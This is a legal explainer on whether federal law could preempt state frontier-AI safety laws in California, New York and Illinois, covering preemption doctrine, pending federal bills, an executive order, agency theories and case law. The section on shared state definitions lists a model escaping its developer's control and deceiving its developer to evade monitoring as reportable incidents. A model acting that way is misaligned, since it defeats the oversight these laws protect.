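# Federal preemption of state AI safety rules: how to tell which state duties survive

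## State AI safety duties, federal proposals and the kinds of preemption

Preemption is the displacement of state law by valid federal law. Congress and state legislatures can often regulate the same business at the same time, and a company usually obeys both. But when Congress wants a single national rule, or a state rule conflicts with a federal one, the federal rule prevails and the state can no longer enforce its own, either entirely or where the two overlap.

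Preemption matters for AI because the states legislated first. In September 2025 California enacted a safety law for developers of "frontier" AI models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones. New York followed that December and Illinois in July 2026. These laws require the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to state officials. Illinois will also require them to hire outside auditors. No federal statute yet governs frontier AI safety, but members of Congress have proposed several, and most would override at least part of the state laws.

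Judges would decide which state duties survive, usually taking each duty separately. A state might therefore lose its deadline for reporting incidents but keep its protection for whistleblowers. Courts have had few chances to apply preemption to AI, so most of the guidance comes from older disputes over pesticides, medical devices, drugs, cars and other regulated products.

### The Supremacy Clause and the kinds of preemption

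The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it even when their own state's law conflicts. The clause gives Congress no power to legislate, so a federal law can displace state law only if another part of the Constitution authorizes it, most often the clause that lets Congress regulate commerce among the states.

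Federal law can preempt state law in several ways, which a hypothetical example can illustrate. Suppose Congress passes a Ladder Act requiring every household ladder to carry a label stating the heaviest load it can bear.

Express preemption is preemption stated in the text of a federal statute. For example, if a federal Ladder Act barred states from imposing labeling requirements on ladders, a state could not enforce a rule requiring an extra warning about power lines. The provision would not preempt a state rule on rung thickness, because that is not a labeling requirement, though lawyers can argue for years over less clear cases.

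Implied preemption is preemption that a court infers from a federal law's scope or from a conflict between that law and a state rule. A court may infer it when the federal law has no express preemption clause, or when it has one that does not cover the state rule.

Courts sparingly infer field preemption from the scope of federal law, when it governs a subject so fully that states may add nothing to it. If the Ladder Act created a federal office that approved every design, inspected every factory and licensed every seller, a court could conclude that Congress had taken over the whole subject. A state ladder rule would then fall even if it matched the federal rule word for word.

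Conflict preemption requires only that one state rule conflict with one federal rule. In its strictest form, impossibility, no one can obey both, for example if the Ladder Act requires a red label and a state bans red labels. A state rule that is merely tougher does not make it impossible to obey both. If federal law requires a ladder to hold 200 pounds and the state requires 250, a manufacturer can satisfy both by building for 250.

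Obstacle preemption is the looser form, in which the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose. Suppose the Ladder Act lets manufacturers choose among several kinds of non-slip feet because Congress wants to learn which kind works best, and a state then requires rubber. A manufacturer can comply with both laws by fitting rubber feet, but the state has removed a choice that Congress meant to leave open, and a court could strike down the state rule for that reason. Judges disagree more about obstacle preemption than about impossibility preemption because so much depends on what they think Congress's purpose was.

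Congress can also preserve some state law by including a savings clause in a federal statute, such as a sentence in the Ladder Act that leaves states free to regulate ladders on building sites. Savings clauses often preserve generally applicable laws, which do not single out the regulated subject. For example, a state fraud statute applies to a ladder seller who lies about a ladder's strength just as it applies to a used-car dealer. Whether a particular law is generally applicable or specific to ladders is open to dispute.

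Finally, Congress can make a federal standard a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. If the federal standard is 200 pounds, a state may require 250 only if that standard is a floor.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, and on September 29, 2025 he signed a less strict bill, SB 53, in its place (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025 and a negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the original text with one closely resembling California's law. Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law on July 6, 2026 and was the first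 of the three to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The three laws share what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as a core template, and the sharing goes down to the definitions. A "catastrophic risk" in all three is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type:

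- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- it escapes the control of its developer or user.

Developers must report any "critical safety incident", a narrower category than the phrase suggests. Theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also counts. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

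The details below come from the enacted text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the amending bill published by the New York State Senate (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, later fine-tuning included | Same | Same |
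| "Large" developer | Over $500 million gross revenue in the previous calendar year, with affiliates | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Large developers; yearly review | Same, described "in detail" | Same as California, from 2028 |
| Report with each new model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of risk assessments | Same | Same, with the summaries in machine-readable form |
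| Risk from the developer's internal use | Large developers send the state a summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Same, on a schedule the state accepts | Same, on a schedule the state accepts |
| Incident reports | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred; same 24-hour rule | 72 hours from having reason to believe so; same 24-hour rule |
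| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly for large developers, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules | No retaliation; notice of rights; anonymous internal channel at large developers | None | Largely the same as California |
| Registration with the state | None | Large developers, renewed every two years, plus a share of the running costs | Large developers, renewed yearly, plus a fee |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
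| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties January 1, 2028 |

Under these duties, the developer writes much of its own rule, which will matter to a court. The statutes require the framework to cover fixed topics, including how the company sets risk thresholds, secures its model weights and decides whether to release a model, but they leave the answers to the company. They then penalize a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. In the July commentary *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) gives xAI as an example of how little this can require. He writes that the company complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones document that describes its practices in general terms. California therefore enforces partly a duty to disclose and partly a duty to keep a promise, and a federal law could displace one without the other.

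The penalty clauses apply only to large developers, and only the state attorney general can sue under them. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a report with each release and report its incidents, but it faces no fine under those clauses for failing to do so. In both California and Illinois, the main whistleblower protections cover only employees whose work is assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff rely on each state's general whistleblower law.

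Under Illinois's audit rule, the auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the Illinois requirements. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The statute sets no level of safety that a model has to reach.

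The duties in New York's RAISE Act can also expand. The office that administers the act, inside the state's Department of Financial Services, may write rules and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. A court that compares the act with a federal statute in 2028 may therefore have to examine requirements that are not in the text taking effect in January 2027.

All three legislatures expected federal rules. California and New York allow state officials to designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own, and a developer that opts for that standard and meets it has satisfied the state's reporting rule, though New York still requires a copy of each report. Illinois's agency must designate qualifying federal rules, and following them counts as compliance with the whole act, but a federal rule qualifies only if it also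 requires equivalent outside audits. Under a separate provision, California's SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. This provision changes little because the Supremacy Clause would produce the same result without it.

### The federal proposals so far

Five federal texts have appeared since 2025, and none is law as of early December 2026.

1. In 2025 a budget bill carried a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate struck out that July by 99 votes to 1, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts.
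2. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act (GAAIA), which joined federal duties for frontier developers to a three-year bar on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development.
3. On July 23, 2026 the same two members and four colleagues, three from each party in all, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925, with a narrower bar directed at state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting.
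4. On November 19, 2026 Trahan proposed changes to the FRONTIER Act, the November revision, which would make it a federal floor.
5. The SAFE AI Act exists as an outline rather than as a bill.

GAAIA was never formally introduced. Obernolte said the sponsors were releasing it to hear from stakeholders, experts and the public before introducing it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, with no later action. In the Senate, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that those talks had stalled by late September and that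 Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

In the meantime, a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to share models with the government before release. On June 12 the administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that this in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Neither step imposes a standing duty like those the three states have enacted.

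Much of the federal draft language comes from the state laws. Bullock notes that GAAIA took some of its transparency provisions almost verbatim from SB 53. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and the 72-hour deadline of New York and Illinois, and its yearly compliance audit closely follows Illinois's. The bill still differs from the state laws in places. It would require developers to report stolen weights even if nobody was hurt. It also defines a large developer differently, as one that took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A frontier developer with $600 million in revenue last year and $300 million of AI spending over three years would be large under all three state laws but not under the bill. One with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would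 be large under the bill but not under the state laws.

The bill adds a tier with no state counterpart. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a federally licensed private assessor, to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan identifies SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the intended targets of the bill's section on state law.

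### The order of the questions

To find out whether a given state duty survives a given federal law, a court can work through five questions:

1. Does the federal law have the power to preempt?
2. What does its express clause cover?
3. What does it save?
4. Does it fill the field?
5. Do the two laws conflict?

The first question is whether the federal measure has the power to preempt state law, because if it doesn't, the other questions are irrelevant. A statute within Congress's powers can preempt, a bill cannot until it is enacted, and an executive order, such as the December 2025 order on state AI laws, needs separate examination. The express preemption clause and the savings clause come next, because Congress's wording is the best evidence of what it meant to displace. Field and conflict preemption come last because they rest on inference, but either can still defeat a state duty that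 survives the first three questions.

The power-line warning shows how a state rule can survive the first four questions and fail the last. Congress can regulate ladders because they are sold across state lines, so the Ladder Act can preempt state law. Its express clause forbids state labeling requirements, and the warning is one. But if a savings clause preserves state rules on electrical hazards, the warning escapes the express clause, and the savings clause is also a sign that Congress did not mean to occupy the whole field. However, if the Act also requires the label to state the maximum load and nothing else, and the state requires its warning on that same label, no manufacturer can obey both, so the state rule is preempted.

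A court would apply these questions to each duty separately. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 each contain a severability clause, which keeps the rest of the act in force if a court strikes down part of it. For example, Illinois could lose its audit requirement and still require incident reports within 72 hours.

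## Whether any federal law has the power to displace the state rule

Congress has not yet legislated on frontier AI safety, so anyone who argues that federal law already displaces SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 has to rely on an older statute, an agency's action or the President's executive order of December 2025. The Supremacy Clause gives priority only to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties. A federal regulation can also preempt state law, but only if it is within the power that a statute gave the agency.

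Federal policy preferences cannot displace a state rule, because preemption has to come from the Constitution or a valid statute. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), three immigrants without work authorization challenged their Kansas convictions for using other people's Social Security numbers on tax-withholding forms. They argued that federal immigration law left such prosecutions to federal authorities, and that state prosecutions could upset federal priorities. The Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Alito wrote that the Supremacy Clause favors federal laws, "not the criminal law enforcement priorities or preferences of federal officers".

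The federal government supported Kansas in that case, so the Court did not have to choose between a state and an administration that objected to the state's law. A SCOTUSblog commentary describes the sentence about preferences as unnecessary to the decision. It also notes the tension with *Arizona v. United States* (2012), in which the majority gave weight to enforcement priorities set out in federal memoranda. But those priorities came with a detailed immigration statute, and there is no comparable statute for AI.

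### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on December 11, 2025. It sets a policy of "minimally burdensome" national regulation and singles out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination for criticism. An executive order can have the force of law when the President issues it under a power granted by the Constitution or a statute, as with economic sanctions. This order, however, imposes no duties on AI companies and gives them no rights. Its operative sections instruct federal officials, and one directs them to draft a recommendation for a statute that would preempt state AI laws. That statute would probably not be needed if the order could preempt those laws itself. A developer sued by California's attorney general therefore could not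 cite the order as a defense.

It could still matter indirectly, through five tools.

**Lawsuits.** Trump gave the Attorney General 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department set it up in a memo dated January 9, 2026, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026). In April the department joined a suit against Colorado, apparently the first federal attempt of its kind, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). In August it filed a statement of interest, a brief from a government that is not a party, to support xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). Neither case concerns a frontier safety law. The department also has a separate, newer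 AI task force that coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026).

The Commerce Department had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list had to include laws that require models to alter truthful outputs, and laws that may compel developers to disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment. The second category could reach the three frontier laws, which consist largely of disclosure duties. It is not clear that Commerce has published the list since the deadline. Even if it has, a state can keep enforcing a listed law.

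A funding condition does not preempt a state law, because the state can refuse the money and keep the law. Courts also ask whether Congress authorized the condition, and an executive order cannot supply that authorization. Under Trump's executive order, states whose AI laws are on the Commerce list would lose their remaining "non-deployment" money from the federal broadband program known as BEAD, to the extent that federal law allows. No state can lose money under this provision until Commerce lists its law. Trump also told agencies to consider whether they could reserve discretionary grants for states that have no conflicting AI law or that agree not to enforce one.

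The chairman of the **Federal Communications Commission (FCC)** must open a proceeding within 90 days of the list's publication on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws, so a delay at Commerce also delays the FCC. FedScoop reported that Chairman Brendan Carr told Congress the agency would open the proceeding and was "open-minded" about the result. The FCC had already asked about state AI laws in a notice of inquiry in September 2025, three months before the order.

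**The Federal Trade Commission (FTC)** also had 90 days to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. It voted 2–0 to release a proposed policy statement in July 2026, almost four months late. The comment period closed on July 31, according to the record of the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

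So the order has led to litigation and a proposal, but neither has displaced a frontier safety duty. The order hasn't stopped states from legislating either. By June, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), states were increasingly passing the laws Trump had warned them against. Illinois enacted SB 315 a few weeks later.

### Why an agency needs authority over the subject

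Unlike the order, the FCC and FTC could preempt state law, because Congress has given both agencies power to regulate. But that power covers only particular subjects, and courts have repeatedly refused to let the FCC preempt state law outside them.

*Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) arose after the FCC tried to make states use its method of calculating depreciation on telephone equipment, even when setting rates for local service. The Communications Act denied the FCC authority over intrastate service, but the FCC argued that the states' methods frustrated its national policy. The Supreme Court answered that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it power, and that an agency cannot expand its own power by preempting state law to further a good policy.

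In 2018 the FCC repealed its net neutrality rules, which had prohibited internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic. It did so by reclassifying broadband as an "information service", a category over which the Communications Act gives it little regulatory power. The same order barred states from adopting net neutrality rules. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld most of the repeal but struck down the bar on state rules, because the FCC, by reclassifying broadband, had given up the authority it needed to preempt the states. The court left room for later claims that a particular state law conflicted with the federal order.

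Internet providers then argued in two states that state law was undoing a federal decision to leave broadband alone. In *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the Ninth Circuit declined to block California's 2018 net neutrality law. It held that an agency's decision not to regulate has no preemptive force when the agency had no power to regulate. In *New York State Telecommunications Association v. James* (2024), the Second Circuit applied the same reasoning to a New York law that requires providers to offer low-income households a $15-a-month plan. That ruling was 2–1, so the point is open to dispute, but the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

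Federal trial courts in California must follow the Ninth Circuit's decision, and those in New York must follow the Second Circuit's. A challenge to SB 53 or the RAISE Act in those courts would therefore face binding precedent against preemption by an agency without authority. Illinois is in the Seventh Circuit, where the two rulings are only persuasive.

An agency with authority over a subject can sometimes preempt state law by deciding that the subject is best left unregulated, because that decision uses power Congress granted. Congress can also expressly authorize an agency to set aside certain state laws, as it has done for the FCC.

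### The FCC and FTC theories

Section 253 of the Communications Act bars state requirements that "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" any company from providing telecommunications service, and it directs the FCC to preempt them. Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025) reported that FCC Chair Carr had raised the provision in September 2025 and suggested that states might be regulating some AI services too heavily.

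The theory fits poorly with the Act's definition of "telecommunications" as sending information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, without changing its form or content. A chatbot generates new content, so it does not meet this definition, and companies that develop models are not telecommunications providers merely because their customers reach them online. Even for a telephone company, Section 253 would displace a state law only if the law prohibited service in effect, and the section preserves nondiscriminatory state rules that protect public safety and consumers. In December 2025, a bipartisan group of 23 attorneys general listed state laws on subjects such as AI-assisted rent setting and consumer scams and argued that none was "remotely related to limiting the entry or operation of telecommunications networks", according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General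 Urge FCC to Stand Down*. EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group, told the FCC that Congress had not given the agency jurisdiction to preempt state AI regulations.

The theory might work in a narrow case under Section 253, such as a state regulating the AI that a telephone company uses to route calls so heavily that the company could not offer service. Requiring AI developers to publish a safety framework or report a stolen model would not have that effect. The disclosure standard that Trump asked the FCC to consider has a more basic problem, because the FCC would need a statute that lets it regulate AI developers, and under *Louisiana* it cannot rely on a goal of preempting state law instead. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so the FCC would have to persuade judges that its reading is the best one.

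The FTC has stronger authority because Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices across most of the economy, including by AI companies. The rest of the argument for preemption is harder to make. A policy statement announces how an agency reads the law and plans to enforce it, but it does not have the force of a regulation, so only Section 5 itself could preempt a state law.

The FTC (2026) argues for implied, not express, preemption under Section 5. It reasons that consumers expect an AI system to pursue the objectives they give it, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers the outputs toward another goal. It concludes that a state law requiring such steering is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts" with federal law. Its main example is Colorado, where it says liability for discriminatory outcomes could push developers to alter their models' outputs.

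In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), Sayyed accepts that several elements of the proposal rest on well-established Section 5 principles but thinks others depart from them. The harder objection is that there may be no conflict between the state and federal rules. By the FTC's own account, a company can avoid deception by telling users truthfully and prominently what its model aims to do. If so, the company can usually obey the state law and disclose that it is doing so. In *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter notes that state duties on transparency and risk management can arguably coexist with truthful disclosure. The firm adds that the FTC might fall back on obstacle preemption by arguing that state laws make undisclosed distortion more likely.

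Two advocacy groups went further in their comments. EPIC (2026) said it is false to suggest that a company might deceive consumers by complying with state AI laws, and EFF (2026) argued that the FTC cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced. EFF's wording is slightly too broad, since Section 5 is an act of Congress and would override a state law that actually required deception.

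This theory fits the frontier laws poorly in any case, because none of them requires a developer to change a model's answers. SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, much like Section 5's own prohibition.

### The Colorado lawsuit

The only federal suit so far against a broad state AI law did not rest on preemption. Colorado's SB 24-205, enacted in 2024 and due to take effect on June 30, 2026, required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination by high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or lending. On April 9, 2026, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued Colorado's attorney general. *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary and docket of the case, lists six constitutional claims under the First Amendment and the Commerce, Due Process and Equal Protection Clauses.

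xAI's free speech claims were that the act compelled speech, discriminated by viewpoint and burdened users, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains. The Justice Department intervened on April 24 with a complaint based on equal protection alone. It argued that the act pressured companies to adjust their systems by race and sex in order to remove disparities, and it objected to an exemption for efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The choice of ground had a practical side too. A provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the United States a right to intervene in equal protection cases that the Attorney General certifies as important, and the judge admitted it the same day.

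On April 27 a magistrate judge stopped Colorado from enforcing the act. Colorado had agreed to the order, and the judge did not decide whether the act was constitutional. The order also covers investigations and any replacement law enacted in the same legislative session. It lasts until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which xAI does not have to file until 28 days after Colorado finishes writing rules for the law.

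Colorado then repealed the act, which was at the center of the federal campaign, and replaced it with a revised one before the FTC released its proposal (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The FTC says that the replacement raises similar concerns. As of mid-November, the docket showed no injunction motion and no ruling on any claim. We can therefore learn little from the case about how a court would treat a state AI law, though neither xAI nor the Justice Department thought preemption worth pleading in April.

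The difference between these grounds affects what Congress can do about them:

| Ground | Raised against Colorado by | What the challenger must show | Could Congress save the state law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Nobody | A valid federal law displaces it | Yes, by changing the federal law |
| Free speech | xAI | It restricts or compels speech without enough justification | No |
| Interstate commerce | xAI | It discriminates against or unduly burdens commerce among the states | Yes, by authorizing it |
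| Vagueness (due process) | xAI | It does not give fair notice of what it forbids | No |
| Equal protection | xAI and the United States | It classifies people unlawfully | No |

Free speech is the most likely of the other grounds for challenging a frontier law, because requirements to publish a framework and report on risks both compel disclosure. A savings clause would not help a state against that claim. Winning it might not help the federal government either, since the FRONTIER Act would require many of the same disclosures and would also be subject to the First Amendment. The interstate commerce claim needs no federal statute, which makes it attractive to challengers while Congress is still debating. But the Supreme Court narrowed that claim in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which upheld a California ban on selling certain pork even though most of the cost fell on farmers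 in other states.

### Congress must regulate private actors, not states

A federal statute clears up most of these problems of authority. One constitutional limit remains, and it applies to Congress itself.

In 1992 Congress barred states from authorizing sports gambling but did not make the gambling itself a federal offense. New Jersey legalized it anyway, and the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) and the major professional leagues sued. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) the Supreme Court struck down the federal provision. Under the Court's "anticommandeering" doctrine, Congress may not order a state to pass a law, keep one or refrain from passing one. A valid preemption provision must rest on one of Congress's powers, and it must be best read as regulating private actors, by restricting them or giving them rights. Federal marijuana law meets the second requirement because it punishes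 the person who possesses the drug. The federal ban still applies in a state that repeals its own.

For AI, the federal power to preempt is doubtful when Congress imposes a moratorium with no federal standard behind it, like the one the Senate struck out in 2025. The version the House passed would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models or systems. That seems to be only an order to the states.

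Jared Riggs, a Yale law student, argues in *Moratoria After Murphy* that a federal moratorium on state AI laws would be valid even if it were worded as a ban on state lawmaking. He relies on *Murphy* itself, where the Court gave more weight to what a clause does than to how Congress phrased it. The Airline Deregulation Act also says that states may not enact or enforce certain laws, and the Court accepted it because it gives airlines a right to operate free of state rules on prices, routes and services.

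A better objection is that the airline statute left federal rules in place. *Murphy* describes every form of preemption as based on a law that "regulates the conduct of private actors, not the States", and a bare moratorium leaves AI developers with no federal duties. Riggs answers that a federal law can preempt by granting a right, as the Civil Rights Act of 1866 did when it gave citizens an equal right to make contracts without creating a regulatory scheme. He also notes that the Supreme Court has never struck down an express preemption clause for lacking a federal regulatory scheme, and that such a scheme would not cure an unconstitutional order to the states. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court refused to let Congress make local officers run background checks, even though Congress regulated gun sales extensively.

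Another objection is that a moratorium on new state laws would leave older ones in force, so it is hard to name any conduct that the federal law entitles everyone to engage in. Suppose California bans students from using AI to write essays, Congress then imposes the moratorium, and Montana passes the same ban. Montana students could still use AI to write their essays, while California students could not. Riggs responds by defining the right as a right not to be subject to state laws of a specified kind passed after a specified date. He compares it to the constitutional protection of religious exercise, which does not let Catholics speed on the way to Mass but does protect them from laws that single out religion.

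Congress has legislated this way before. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred new state taxes on internet access, imposed no federal tax in their place, and for years let some states keep the taxes they already had.

Even if Congress can recast any ban on state laws as a private right to be free of them, *Murphy* would still forbid the gambling provision, which gave casinos and bettors no freedom and pushed states to keep their prohibitions. An AI moratorium would instead lift burdens from private companies, which makes Riggs's side the stronger one. However, the Supreme Court has not decided a case on a moratorium without any federal standard, and a challenger could fairly quote *Murphy*'s language about regulating private conduct.

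The GAAIA draft and the FRONTIER Act are safer on this point because both would impose federal duties on developers. A court could read their limits on state law as giving developers a right to build AI models subject only to federal rules and whatever state rules Congress leaves in place, much as the Supreme Court read the airline statute. For a moratorium that imposes no such duties, Riggs suggests writing the right into the text by making all persons immune from civil liability under any state AI law passed after a certain date.

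## How far an express preemption clause reaches

Once Congress has enacted a valid statute with a preemption clause, the argument moves to the clause's wording. Most clauses name a subject, such as airline fares or commercial email, and use a few trigger words that determine how closely a state law must be tied to that subject before it falls. Congress has chosen triggers of very different strength:

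| Trigger words | Statute or bill | What a state law must do to fall |
|---|---|---|
| "relate to" | ERISA, the 1974 statute on employee benefits | Refer to a benefit plan or have a connection with one |
| "related to" | Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 | Affect airline prices, routes or services, even indirectly |
| "covering" | Federal Railroad Safety Act of 1970 | Address a subject that a federal safety regulation already deals with |
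| "expressly regulates" | CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 | Regulate commercial email by name |
| "specifically regulating" | GAAIA | Regulate AI model development, by name or perhaps only in effect |
| "imposes new substantive obligations" | FRONTIER Act | Impose duties on AI developers in one of three subjects, though the meaning of "new" is unclear |

### From "relate to" to "expressly regulates"

Almost any law has some connection with almost anything, so the Supreme Court has limited the reach of "relate to". In *New York State Conference of Blue Cross & Blue Shield Plans v. Travelers Insurance* (1995), it let New York keep a surcharge on some patients' hospital bills. The surcharge made certain insurers more expensive for benefit plans but did not dictate what the plans did.

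The airline statute shows how far the phrase "relating to" can reach. In the late 1980s a group of state attorneys general wrote guidelines on how airlines could advertise fares, and Texas threatened to enforce them through its general consumer protection law, which did not mention airlines. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court blocked Texas anyway, because limits on advertising fares affect the fares.

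For railroads, Congress let state safety rules stand until the Secretary of Transportation issues a regulation "covering the subject matter". In *CSX Transportation v. Easterwood* (1993), a train had killed a truck driver at a Georgia crossing, and his widow argued that the train was going too fast and the crossing lacked proper warning devices. Federal rules set a speed limit for that track, and the train was under it, so the speed claim failed. No federal rule covered the warning devices at that crossing, so she could still sue over them.

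The CAN-SPAM Act, which regulates commercial email, has the narrowest trigger. It supersedes only state laws that "expressly" regulate the use of email to send commercial messages, so a state can still apply its general trespass or contract law to a spammer. It also exempts state laws that prohibit falsity or deception in a commercial email, but courts disagree about how far this exception reaches. In *Omega World Travel v. Mummagraphics* (2006), an Oklahoma company sued over inaccurate sender information in 11 travel advertisements. The Fourth Circuit held that the exception protects state rules against real misrepresentation but not state penalties for immaterial errors. In *Hypertouch v. ValueClick* (2011), a California appeals court read the exception more broadly and let the state punish deceptive emails without proof of every element of fraud.

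A similar exception would matter for AI because SB 53 prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk. Neither GAAIA nor the FRONTIER Act has one. Both would preserve generally applicable laws, but a rule written for AI developers is unlikely to qualify.

### How a state reporting duty fell in *Gobeille*

The closest Supreme Court precedent on state reporting mandates is *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual* (2016). Vermont was building a database of health care claims and required insurers and health plans to send in their data. Liberty Mutual ran its own health plan for more than 80,000 people, 137 of them in Vermont. When the state subpoenaed the data from the company that processed the plan's claims, Liberty Mutual told the company not to comply and sued.

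The Court ruled 6–2 that ERISA preempted Vermont's mandate. Justice Kennedy reasoned that reporting, disclosure and recordkeeping are central to what ERISA regulates, and that plans would face heavy costs if every state could set its own rules. Liberty Mutual did not have to prove that Vermont's rule was expensive. Justice Ginsburg's main argument in dissent was that Vermont wanted the data for health policy, a purpose quite different from ERISA's, but the majority held that this difference did not save the mandate.

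AI incident reporting could raise a similar problem. A developer that suffers a serious incident could have to report it to three states on different deadlines, and more states could add their own rules. If Congress barred state laws "relating to" frontier AI safety and created its own reporting system, *Gobeille* would make those state duties very hard to defend, even where they required the same facts as the federal form. Showing that the reports take little time to write would not save them.

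The decision would carry less weight under a narrower clause because it depended on ERISA's broad wording and on the role of reporting in ERISA's scheme. Neither House text on frontier AI uses the phrase "relating to". Justice Breyer suggested in a concurrence that states could ask the federal Labor Department to collect the data for them. The FRONTIER Act would do something similar for AI by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive the federal reports.

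### Whether a court looks at the text or the effect

A court applying a facial test looks at what the state law names, while a court applying a functional test looks at what the law requires in effect. The word "expressly" in CAN-SPAM's preemption clause calls for a facial test. Courts have applied functional tests to many broader clauses, mainly to stop states from drafting around them.

*National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012) is the standard example. The Federal Meat Inspection Act bars states from adding their own requirements for a slaughterhouse's "operations". California required slaughterhouses to immediately euthanize any animal that could not walk, and banned the sale of its meat. Federal rules allowed slaughterhouses to process such pigs after an inspection. California argued that the sales ban was allowed because selling is not an operation. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed.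 Justice Kagan wrote that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses", and that otherwise any state could regulate slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in a way it disliked.

Writing for the Court, Justice Kagan treated state bans on slaughtering horses for food differently because they keep a kind of animal out of the slaughterhouse altogether and do not control how workers handle animals once inside. Under a functional test, then, not every state law that changes a regulated company's business is preempted.

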